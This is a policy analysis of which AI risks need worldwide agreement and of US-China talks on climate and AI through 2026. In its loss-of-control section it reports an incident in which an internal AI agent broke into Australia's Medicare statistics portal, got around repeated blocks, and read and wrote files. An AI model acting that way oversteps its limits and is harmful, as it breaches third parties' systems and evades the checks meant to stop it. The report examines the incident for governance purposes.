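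If the two groups later required members to use only the group's own chips and models, countries would have to choose between them. Companies might need to test the same product twice, and an expert in one group could find it harder to warn the other about an accident. Each side would also depend more on keeping the other out of its supply chain, so it would be less willing to offer access in exchange for good behaviour.

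A complete split is not inevitable, because China may restrict its own best models, which would weaken its offer of AI that anyone can download. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that officials were considering such controls, though Chinese lab leaders said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models.

Graylin recommends that Western countries seek observer status in WAICO and take part in its technical work instead of boycotting it. This would require little of them and could help keep the two groups' tests compatible. Several people Graylin met in China also supported, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation. If both groups adopted such a standard, a country could meet the same safety rules whichever group supplied its chips, and neither group could attract members by offering weaker rules.

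## Which AI risks need worldwide agreement, and which can a coalition handle?

How many countries an AI agreement needs depends on how the harm comes about. Sometimes one careless country can undo everyone else's efforts, while in other cases one capable country can protect everyone. Scott Barrett, the economist whose model predicts that only three countries stay in a treaty, sorted global public goods by this difference in a 2007 book. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which introduces a talk by Barrett on the subject, gives asteroids, polio, international time and climate change as examples.

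### Five kinds of global public good

A stable climate depends on *total effort*. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a coalition that produces a third of the world's emissions can deal with up to a third of the problem. Cuts help even if few countries join, but large emitters outside the coalition limit what it can achieve.

Other goods depend on the *weakest link*, the country that does least. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* cites the classic example of an island protected by dykes. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, however high the others are. Similarly, a virus that survives in one country can spread again. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and the eradication campaign would have failed without reaching Somalia. Every state has to take part, though rich states can pay for poor ones.

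Asteroid defence needs only a *single best effort*. A country that deflects an asteroid saves everyone, so a government with the technology can act alone or with a few partners.

*Mutual restraint* means that states refrain from doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. It requires agreement from nearly all the states capable of doing it, but from no others. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

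Finally, *coordination* means countries follow the same rule because a shared rule is useful, as with time zones. A country that ignores the rule mostly inconveniences itself, so a few large countries can adopt it first and others have a reason to join them.

An AI agreement might need every state, every state with frontier AI, or only a group of like-minded states. Frontier AI is now mainly in the United States and China, plus a few countries with smaller developers. A small group is enough only if it includes the states the agreement needs. The G7, for example, includes the United States but not China.

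### Three developers, two of them careful

Suppose three developers in different countries each independently have a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. If two of them improve their safeguards and cut their chance to 0.5% each, the combined chance falls to 3.0%. If all three do, it falls to 1.5%.

The two careful developers therefore achieve about two-thirds of the risk reduction that all three could, without the third's agreement. The remaining risk still accumulates. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is 45% if nobody improves, 26% if two do and 14% if all three do.

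This calculation no longer holds if the third developer benefits from the others slowing down. It might attract their customers and take greater risks with more powerful systems. If its yearly risk rises above 4.9%, the total risk is higher than if nobody had improved. But the third developer might also copy some of the safeguards without signing anything. If that cuts its risk to 1%, the total falls to 2.0%.

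A coalition of two also achieves much less when there are many developers. If twenty developers each pose a 2% risk, the total risk is 33%, and it falls only to 31% if two of them are careful.

The risk of accidents depends on developers' total effort, but deliberate misuse is much closer to a weakest-link problem because an attacker can choose which model to use. If each of three models independently refuses a request for help with a weapon 10% of the time, an attacker who tries all three almost always gets help. If two developers raise their refusal rate to 95%, the attacker still succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 14% if all three do.

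### Loss of control

An AI system that escapes its operators would most likely come from one of the few developers at the frontier, so an agreement to prevent escapes needs every state with frontier AI. The United States and China would be enough for now, since they have most of the large-scale compute. A coalition of democracies could act only as the two careful developers do in the example.

The main objection to relying on a few powers is that the number of capable developers may grow. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that the approach also depends on the dangers and benefits of more powerful systems. Limiting how many states have the technology may be enough if developers learn to control a certain class of systems and more powerful ones offer little extra benefit. But if each new system brings new dangers and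 a large reward, having fewer developers only delays a disaster.

A small breach in Australia in June 2026 shows how an AI system can harm a country that has no say over its developer. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal AI agent to look into medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

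At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent got around the blocks. The agent read non-public files and wrote files to the server. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it accessed anyone's personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not report it to Australia until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. The team emailed an address that the public can use to report security problems. The agency in charge noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

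Australia can repair the portal, and its government plans an AI safety law for 2027. It also has some power over foreign companies that want to do business there. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even countries behind in technology can fine multinationals billions of dollars. But Australia cannot inspect how OpenAI tests unreleased agents in the United States. An American rule could have required safeguards on internal agents and prompt warnings to their victims. Preventing a similar breach therefore depends mostly on the developer's home country. Warnings would work better if every state had an office that read them promptly, and coordinating this worldwide would take little effort.

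Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026) reports that Albanese appealed to the United States and China to cooperate on AI risks. More than 20 leaders, including Albanese, then signed a joint call for greater oversight, according to The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026). President Trump rejected the idea that countries should rein in AI together, as AAP News' *'Wait and see'* reports.

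*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* argues that no country can escape AI's risks, so the United Nations should be at the centre of a worldwide system. This combines two reasons for including every state. One is that the danger can't be reduced without them all, which isn't true of loss of control at present. The other is that people who may be harmed should have a say in preventing it, which is true whether or not their government can help prevent it. The second reason supports giving Australia a voice, but it doesn't mean the United States and China should wait for all 193 UN members before acting.

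### Biological misuse and cyber-attacks

AI could help people with modest resources make biological or chemical weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far more toxic. An attacker would still have to make the molecule, but could get help from the least guarded model and materials from the least careful supplier.

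Biological misuse is therefore mainly a weakest-link problem, and preventing it would ideally involve every state. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote a biosecurity organisation's estimate that 94% of countries have no national oversight of *dual-use research*, which is research that could also be used to cause harm. The organisation wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

A coalition can still greatly reduce the risk of an attack, because an attacker has to complete several steps. In the earlier example, the attacker had a 91% chance of getting help from AI even though two developers were careful. If controls on DNA suppliers cut the chance of getting the materials to 20%, the attacker would get both about 18% of the time. The countries that host the main suppliers could impose these controls without persuading every AI developer to be careful.

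One precedent is the Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the EU coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. China is not a member, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. But detecting an outbreak early requires nearly every country to take part, since a new disease could first appear anywhere.

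Cyber-attackers can also choose which model to use, but countries can more easily defend themselves individually. A bank can protect its own systems, and a company that fixes a flaw in widely used software helps everyone who installs the update. Finding a fix therefore depends on the single best effort, since only one organisation has to succeed. Like-minded states can share warnings and fixes without waiting for governments that carry out attacks themselves. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024, only 322 of which affected more than one member state.

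A few powers could not easily agree to stop launching cyberattacks on each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once the other side knows about it, so governments would be unwilling to let anyone count their weapons. The best argument for including more countries is that those with few experts may install security fixes too late, and attackers can use the unprotected computers to reach other countries. Rich countries could reduce this problem by paying for help, without first negotiating a worldwide treaty.

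### Open-weight models

One company can make a dangerous model available to the whole world, so preventing its release is a weakest-link problem. It requires the agreement of every state whose developers could train such a model. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of those developers today. But open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so the agreement would have to cover new developers soon after they caught up.

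Users in other countries might object even if their governments' consent was not strictly necessary. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many models. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, grew from a small minority of its traffic in February to a majority in September. They handle about two-thirds of the text processed for users in developing countries. If two powers stopped the release of such models, people who had no part in the decision would lose a cheap service.

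A narrower rule could avoid some of this conflict. For example, it could let developers publish ordinary models but not those that give real help with biological weapons. The countries involved would then have to agree on a test for that ability, which is easier than agreeing on whether to publish models at all.

### Military use and nuclear command

Keeping AI from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons requires mutual restraint among the nine states that have them. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should make that decision. Yang notes that nuclear weapons belong to a handful of states, in known places and under clear chains of command, which is not true of most AI risks. An agreement among a few powers can therefore address much of this risk. But an accidental war between India and Pakistan would also affect the rest of the world, so a promise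 by the United States and China alone is not enough.

Autonomous weapons concern many more governments, because a drone that picks its own targets is far easier to build than a nuclear missile. The Carnegie paper argues that a treaty banning them is unrealistic, since the United States and other military powers have resisted limits. It suggests starting with the question of how existing laws of war apply and with *confidence-building measures*, which reduce the danger of misunderstanding. During the Cold War, these included the hotline between Washington and Moscow and visits to observe military exercises. Governments could tell each other which AI-enabled weapons they have deployed and how autonomous those weapons are.

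There is historical reason to doubt that even a few powers would accept strict limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Major powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but they already had a stronger deterrent in nuclear weapons. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it. The United States accepted limits on missile defence when the technology hardly worked, then withdrew once it looked more promising.

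On this evidence, a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches is one of the easier ones to obtain, because a government gives up little by making it. A government would give up much more by promising not to use AI to find targets or plan attacks.

### Elections and children

Governments can do a lot about fake videos of candidates by regulating the platforms that show them to their own voters. These regulations mostly protect the country that adopts them, so like-minded states can share methods and evidence without a worldwide agreement. A rule against interfering in foreign elections would require mutual restraint, so the governments that interfere would have to accept it.

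Voluntary agreements may change little. The Carnegie paper notes that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, adopted voluntary AI principles in 2021 that oppose mass surveillance. China and Russia were among them. Technical measures could attract wider cooperation. China already has rules on labelling AI-generated content, so it might accept a common label format even while disagreeing with democracies about free elections.

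National child safety laws can spread to many countries without a treaty. Australia banned social media accounts for people under 16. Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026) reports that Albanese told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that more than 20 countries had introduced age restrictions or were doing so. That number doesn't measure whether the restrictions protect children.

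A government can apply the same approach to AI chatbots, because companies that want customers in its country have to follow its rules. This works less well against criminals abroad who use open-weight models to make abusive images. To stop them, its police have to cooperate with as many countries as possible, including some that are not like-minded.

### Product standards and jobs

Setting product standards is a coordination problem, since companies and customers gain from common tests. Like-minded states with large markets can set standards first, and others often follow. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the United States, which influences airline safety standards elsewhere by banning flights from airlines that fail to meet its own.

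Worldwide membership is still useful, because countries that write a standard can favour their own companies. The International Organization for Standardization includes 170 national bodies, which gives smaller countries some influence. AI also has too many uses for a single set of rules. The Carnegie paper proposes that existing agencies handle AI in their own fields, such as health and aviation, instead of one new AI agency handling everything.

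Job losses depend heavily on national policy, as the difference between Danish and American data on young workers suggests. Protecting workers in one country does little for workers in another, so it isn't a global public good and doesn't require a minimum number of countries to take part. A government can act alone to pay for retraining or support people who lose their jobs.

This argument is weakest for countries that sell services abroad. If American companies replace Philippine call centres with AI, the Philippines cannot use its labour law to bring the customers back. If a country taxes AI companies to support its workers, the companies may move elsewhere. Governments with large markets could agree on a minimum tax, and they would not need every state to join for it to be worthwhile.

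### Sharing the benefits

Funding access to AI depends on total effort, so every contribution helps. A few rich countries could pay for most of it, though every developing country has an interest in how they spend the money. Britain, with the United States, Canada and the Gates Foundation, has committed $100 million to AI programmes in Africa. That is small compared with the need, since about 2.6 billion people had no internet access when the Carnegie paper appeared.

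The paper compares two models. In the first, a fund would work like Gavi, which makes vaccines cheaper for poor countries by negotiating prices and sharing costs. Recipients could decide whether they needed computing power, data or training. The second resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries get help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. Recipients of AI support would similarly have to follow safety rules.

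The Non-Proliferation Treaty model depends on the main suppliers agreeing on conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union both limited access to nuclear material, so other countries could not get it elsewhere. China now offers AI without Western conditions on democracy or human rights, so recipients have a choice. A few like-minded states can therefore provide the benefits of AI, but they cannot set the conditions for access on their own.

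### How two proposals divide the work

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicts that no single body will govern AI. It proposes a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions with different members, with none in charge. Climate governance already works this way, through the UN convention, the Green Climate Fund, the G20 and networks of cities. The paper divides AI governance into four jobs and suggests different members for each.

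A scientific body would be open to all countries and would involve companies, because they have most of the information. UN agencies would set basic standards for everyone, and groups such as the G7 would adopt stricter ones and invite others to join. Governments, companies, charities and development banks would share the benefits of AI through partnerships. Smaller groups would start the work on security, using export controls and confidence-building measures, although more countries should take part in early warning of a catastrophe.

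The paper predicted that the scientific body would come first and that broad agreement on security would be the hardest part. Both predictions have held up well since March 2024. But dividing governance by job does not settle who must restrain frontier AI. For possible existential risks, the paper suggests learning from the international network that watches for asteroids. A similar network could warn governments about AI, but AI risks, unlike asteroids, are created by developers, and a warning network wouldn't restrain them.

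Emery-Xu and colleagues classify proposals by who enforces the rules and whether they apply to the development, spread or use of AI. Scientists and companies can enforce professional norms, but people break these when doing so brings enough money or power. Like-minded states can set national standards for how people use AI. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States doesn't, French citizens are still better off. Standards for development are harder to keep, because a country may fall behind a rival that ignores them.

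For military AI, they consider three kinds of agreement. In "NPT+", a small club of major powers keeps the most dangerous technology to itself, agrees on rules for its use and shares the economic benefits with outsiders. Under verifiable limits, the major powers also restrict their own development and let others check that they do. An international monopoly would put one body in charge of the most advanced AI, perhaps by controlling advanced chips. The authors think that it is too early to choose among the three, but that keeping the technology within a club may have to come first.

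These options need different members. NPT+ depends on the major powers and could start with export controls imposed without outsiders' agreement. Verifiable limits need every state with frontier AI to join, since one that refused could overtake the rest. A monopoly would need the same states at the start, but it could exclude later developers only if it controlled something they all needed. Smaller countries would have good reason to fear that a great power might take control of the monopoly.

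Carnegie's approach is more useful for deciding where to discuss standards, science and development, because work can begin without waiting for everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues deal more directly with the most serious risks, where the participation of a few powerful states matters most, but neither proposal makes those states willing to join.

The table shows the membership that each risk requires at present. "Few powers" means the United States and China unless the table names others.

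| Risk or task | Type of public good | Who must take part | Would a few powers be enough? | Best argument against this sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Mainly total effort | Every state with frontier AI | Yes, for now | More countries may soon have dangerous systems |
| Biological misuse | Mainly weakest link | Ideally every state | Partly, with the countries that host DNA suppliers | A coalition can block a step that attackers need |
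| Cyber-attacks | Weakest link for attacks, single best effort for fixes | Like-minded states for defence | For many fixes, but not to stop attacks | Poorly protected countries put others at risk |
| Nuclear command | Mutual restraint | All nine nuclear-armed states | Mostly | The rest of the world would suffer from a failure |
| Other military AI | Mutual restraint | Every state with advanced military AI, and more for cheap drones | Only for the most advanced systems | Major powers rarely give up useful weapons |
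| Dangerous open-weight models | Weakest link | Every state able to produce them | Mostly, for now | Users elsewhere would lose access without a say |
| Election interference | Mostly national, with some coordination | Like-minded states | No | States that interfere would remain outside |
| Child safety | Mostly national, with some coordination | Individual states, with wide police cooperation | No | Abusive material crosses borders |
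| Product standards | Coordination | Like-minded states with large markets | Yes, if they include the main markets | Other countries would have to follow rules they did not write |
| Job losses | Mostly national | No minimum | Not necessary | Countries that export services cannot solve the problem alone |
| Sharing benefits | Total effort for funding | Donors and the countries that want help | For much of the funding, with other rich states | Rival suppliers can undercut safety conditions |

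## What happened when the United States and China talked about climate and about AI?

An agreement on loss of control or on dangerous open-weight models would need both the United States and China. The two have cooperated before on climate, another worldwide danger, in negotiations that ran with interruptions from 2013 to 2024. Official talks on AI began in 2024 and have so far produced much less.

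### Climate: targets, a break and a return

In November 2014, after about nine months of private negotiation, Presidents Obama and Xi announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. China would stop its carbon dioxide emissions from growing by about 2030 and get around 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by then. China had never before set a date for its emissions to peak.

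The announcement helped governments reach the Paris Agreement a year later. Kyoto had set targets for some countries and not others, and now the largest emitter in each group was offering a target. The Paris Agreement included the two presidents' formula that countries' responsibilities depend partly on national circumstances. The two countries also joined the agreement on the same day in September 2016. It needed 55 countries with 55% of world emissions to take effect, and these two accounted for 38% by the UN's count. Governments had already decided in 2011 that the next agreement would apply to every country, and the announcement probably made that decision believable.

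Official climate cooperation largely stopped after President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. It restarted in 2021, when President Biden appointed the former secretary of state John Kerry as climate envoy and China brought back Xie Zhenhua, its chief negotiator in Paris. At the Glasgow conference that November, Kerry and Xie announced a joint working group and promised action on methane.

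In September 2021 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned Kerry that climate cooperation could not stay an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by suspending the climate talks and cancelling several military ones. Biden and Xi agreed in Bali that November to resume the climate talks, but Kerry did not return to Beijing until July 2023. The suspension had no visible effect on what China built. The country installed about 87 gigawatts of solar power in 2022, a record at the time, and about 217 in 2023.

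Kerry and Xie's last major result was the Sunnylands statement of November 2023. The two countries backed tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and promised that their 2035 climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases. A month later, governments adopted the tripling goal at the Dubai conference. China's 2035 target, which Xi announced in September 2025, covers all greenhouse gases, but by then the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement again.

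There is little sign of official contact on climate now. In 2025, the State Department closed the office that handled climate negotiations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which lists the results of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, covers aircraft, soybeans and rare earths but not climate. After the next summit, in September, the White House announced that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

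### AI: from Geneva to Washington

Fudan University traces the official AI talks to Biden and Xi's meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, the same week as the Sunnylands statement. Officials then met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

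At the AI talks in Geneva, the United States complained about China's misuse of AI, and China complained about American chip controls. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, published by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The newsletter compares China's approach to its past climate dialogues with the United States, which served partly to steady the wider relationship. Washington was more interested in managing specific risks.

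Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* lists a planned second round of AI talks alongside cooperation on climate change. That round did not take place under Biden. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the two countries went more than two years without official AI talks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from an American national laboratory, describes the results of the Biden-era talks as "modest".

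The firmest result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's summary of the meeting included the same point. This appears to be the only limit on the use of AI that both governments have put in writing, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance.

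Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced afterwards that they had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's list of results does not mention AI. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

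It is unclear when this dialogue first met. GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks* cites two people who expected a meeting devoted to AI in mid-September and a White House official who denied that one was planned. On 20 September, Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, for trade talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence. Four days after the talks, China's commerce ministry announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. By China's account, then, the first session was part of a trade meeting.

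After the Washington summit that week, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's statement kept the ordinary name. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording but did not say that China would adopt it, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The difference is probably harmless, but someone who took the American term literally could argue that the dialogue excludes today's models.

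The two governments also described the agenda differently. On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither subject. As of 17 November no date had been announced for the session, and by early December neither government appears to have reported that it took place. Officials may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as that session.

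### An alert channel without a threshold

Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own AI models. Neither government has said publicly what counts as serious, who would staff the warning channel or what the other side should do after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

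Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The US government can warn China only about incidents it knows of, so the channel depends on companies reporting quickly to their own government, and OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach. If the hospital's engineers found the intrusion first, China would have to guess whether it was an accident or espionage. A threshold for warnings based on intent would not help, because nobody would know the intent yet, but one based on what happened, such as any unauthorised entry into the other country's systems, would cover this case.

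A crisis call also helps only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In September 2026, Trump and Xi's governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The memorandum could make such refusals less likely, but China's one-page statement contained few details.

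### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Trump said on the same day that he would not allow strong AI regulation.

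The other reported result concerns military use, and Bessent described it to CNBC in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the second might not. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons, since an officer who spends a few seconds approving a computer's list of targets is involved but may not be in control.

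*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military pledge will work. The details come from American officials, and neither side appears to have published an agreed text. Xi publicly called in Shenzhen for AI to be kept under human control, which is consistent with Bessent's account but much less specific.

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Nvidia's H200, sold under licence, remains the most advanced chip China can buy, though Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few.

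China went ahead with the meeting anyway, whereas in 2022 it suspended climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. This could mean the AI talks are harder to disrupt, but Taiwan is a far more sensitive subject for China than chips, and China may also have gone ahead because it was hosting a regional summit in Shenzhen.

Chinese officials may also be worried about AI for their own reasons. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not a statement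 of government policy, and its warnings also suit China's campaign for rules made at the UN. But the party controls what Qiushi prints, so senior officials at least find the subject acceptable. That makes it somewhat less likely that China is unworried and would race whatever other countries did.

### Promises and results

| Occasion | What the two governments announced | What had followed by early December 2026 |
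|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2014 (climate) | Emissions targets for both | Both joined the Paris Agreement. US emissions in 2025 were only about a fifth below 2005 levels. China had almost reached its 20% clean energy share by 2024 |
| Glasgow, 2021 (climate) | A joint working group | It met in 2024, after China's suspension of talks |
| Sunnylands, 2023 (climate) | Support for tripling renewables, and 2035 targets for all gases | Governments adopted the tripling goal in Dubai, and China set a target for all gases |
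| Geneva, 2024 (AI) | Further talks | No second round under Biden |
| Lima, 2024 (AI) | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Matching statements, with no means of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 (AI) | A dialogue between governments, according to China | A discussion during trade talks in New York |
| Washington, September 2026 (AI) | A November session and an incident channel | No public report of a separate session, and no public threshold |
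| Shenzhen, November 2026 (AI) | "Minimum guardrails" and humans in military decisions, according to the United States | No published text |

Most of the climate promises had numbers or dates, so it is possible to check them and see that the United States missed its 2025 target. The two governments have not yet defined the minimum guardrails they promised for AI, so nobody could show that either had broken that promise.

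It is early to judge the agreements of the past three months, but the AI talks are not especially new. The two governments announced climate targets 19 months after setting up their first climate working group in April 2013. About 31 months have passed since the Geneva meeting on AI, and for most of that time they held no official talks on it.

### Do the talks depend on leaders?

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a runner-up in a 2026 essay contest, argues that climate cooperation depended on presidents and shrank when they withdrew their support. It also argues that joint research on AI governance survived because it never needed that support.

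The essay gives good evidence that the AI contacts survived. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a *Track II dialogue*, in which experts from both countries meet without formally representing their governments. Private foundations fund the dialogue, which has had twelve rounds. Participants wrote a glossary that sets out American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026, when there were no official talks. A separate series of meetings for scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has been held five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, its participants agreed on five red lines for AI, including that systems should not copy themselves autonomously.

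However, the essay compares official talks on climate with unofficial research on AI. Official AI talks have depended on presidents just as much as climate talks did. They began with a summit in 2023, lapsed after 2024 and restarted with another summit in 2026, although the essay had suggested this administration might never agree to them. In July, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that diplomacy between leaders was irreplaceable and that China wanted to carry out the two presidents' consensus on AI (新京报, *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*, 2026).

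Unofficial climate contacts also survived Trump's first term. Jerry Brown, then governor of California, met Xi in Beijing within a week of Trump's announcement that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. In 2019 the University of California opened a climate institute in partnership with Tsinghua. The essay is right that unofficial contacts survive better than official ones, but this seems to be as true of climate as of AI.

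Contacts also survive more easily when they require nothing from governments. The essay acknowledges that the research rarely reaches policymakers, and no American agency has a procedure for using the glossary's definitions in its own standards. Politics still affects the experts. A participant quoted in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) describes the political relationship between the two countries as one of the main obstacles to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

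Support from presidents isn't enough on its own, either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise further steps. Without them, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Kerry and Xie also had something the AI dialogue lacks, an annual UN conference that could turn their wording into a decision by nearly every country.

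Bessent leads both the AI talks and the trade talks for the United States, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt the AI dialogue. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and its future may depend on Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Miami in mid-December.

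## What is gained and lost by including rivals in safety talks?

Before the United States and China held any official talks on AI, Britain had to decide whether to invite China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Most of the arguments people still make for and against talking to a rival came up in the dispute over the invitation.

### The Bletchley invitation

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* that some of his own party disagreed. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote that China saw AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person expected it to keep to anything agreed at the summit. Britain had already decided to remove the Chinese company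 Huawei from its 5G network, and Truss thought the same concerns should have ruled out inviting China. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak".

Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher China policy, welcomed China's invitation to the summit but saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing". Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) argued that the summit could strengthen Britain's role in AI governance, but only with a delicate approach to China.

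The British government compromised by inviting Chinese officials for the first day and reserving the second for "like-minded" countries. But China said it had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, although Britain had not listed it among the like-minded participants, according to *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023), a republished news report. China did not join that day's agreement on testing models before release.

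China also signed the summit's main declaration, but the declaration committed it to so little that nobody can test Truss's prediction that China would break its word. Sunak could point to one practical result, since China was among the 30 countries that took part in the interim International AI Safety Report the following year.

### What a government can gain

A government can learn from talks what its rival is building and what has gone wrong there. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, made this case on American security grounds at an Asia Society event in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu argued that if the United States refused to talk, it would have no chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. However, a government mostly learns what the other side chooses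 to show. The political and foreign policy officials that China sent to Geneva in 2024 probably could not have told American engineers much about how Chinese companies test their models.

Contact could also prevent one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that the proposed US-China alert system needs only shared vulnerability, not trust. Sun told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early.

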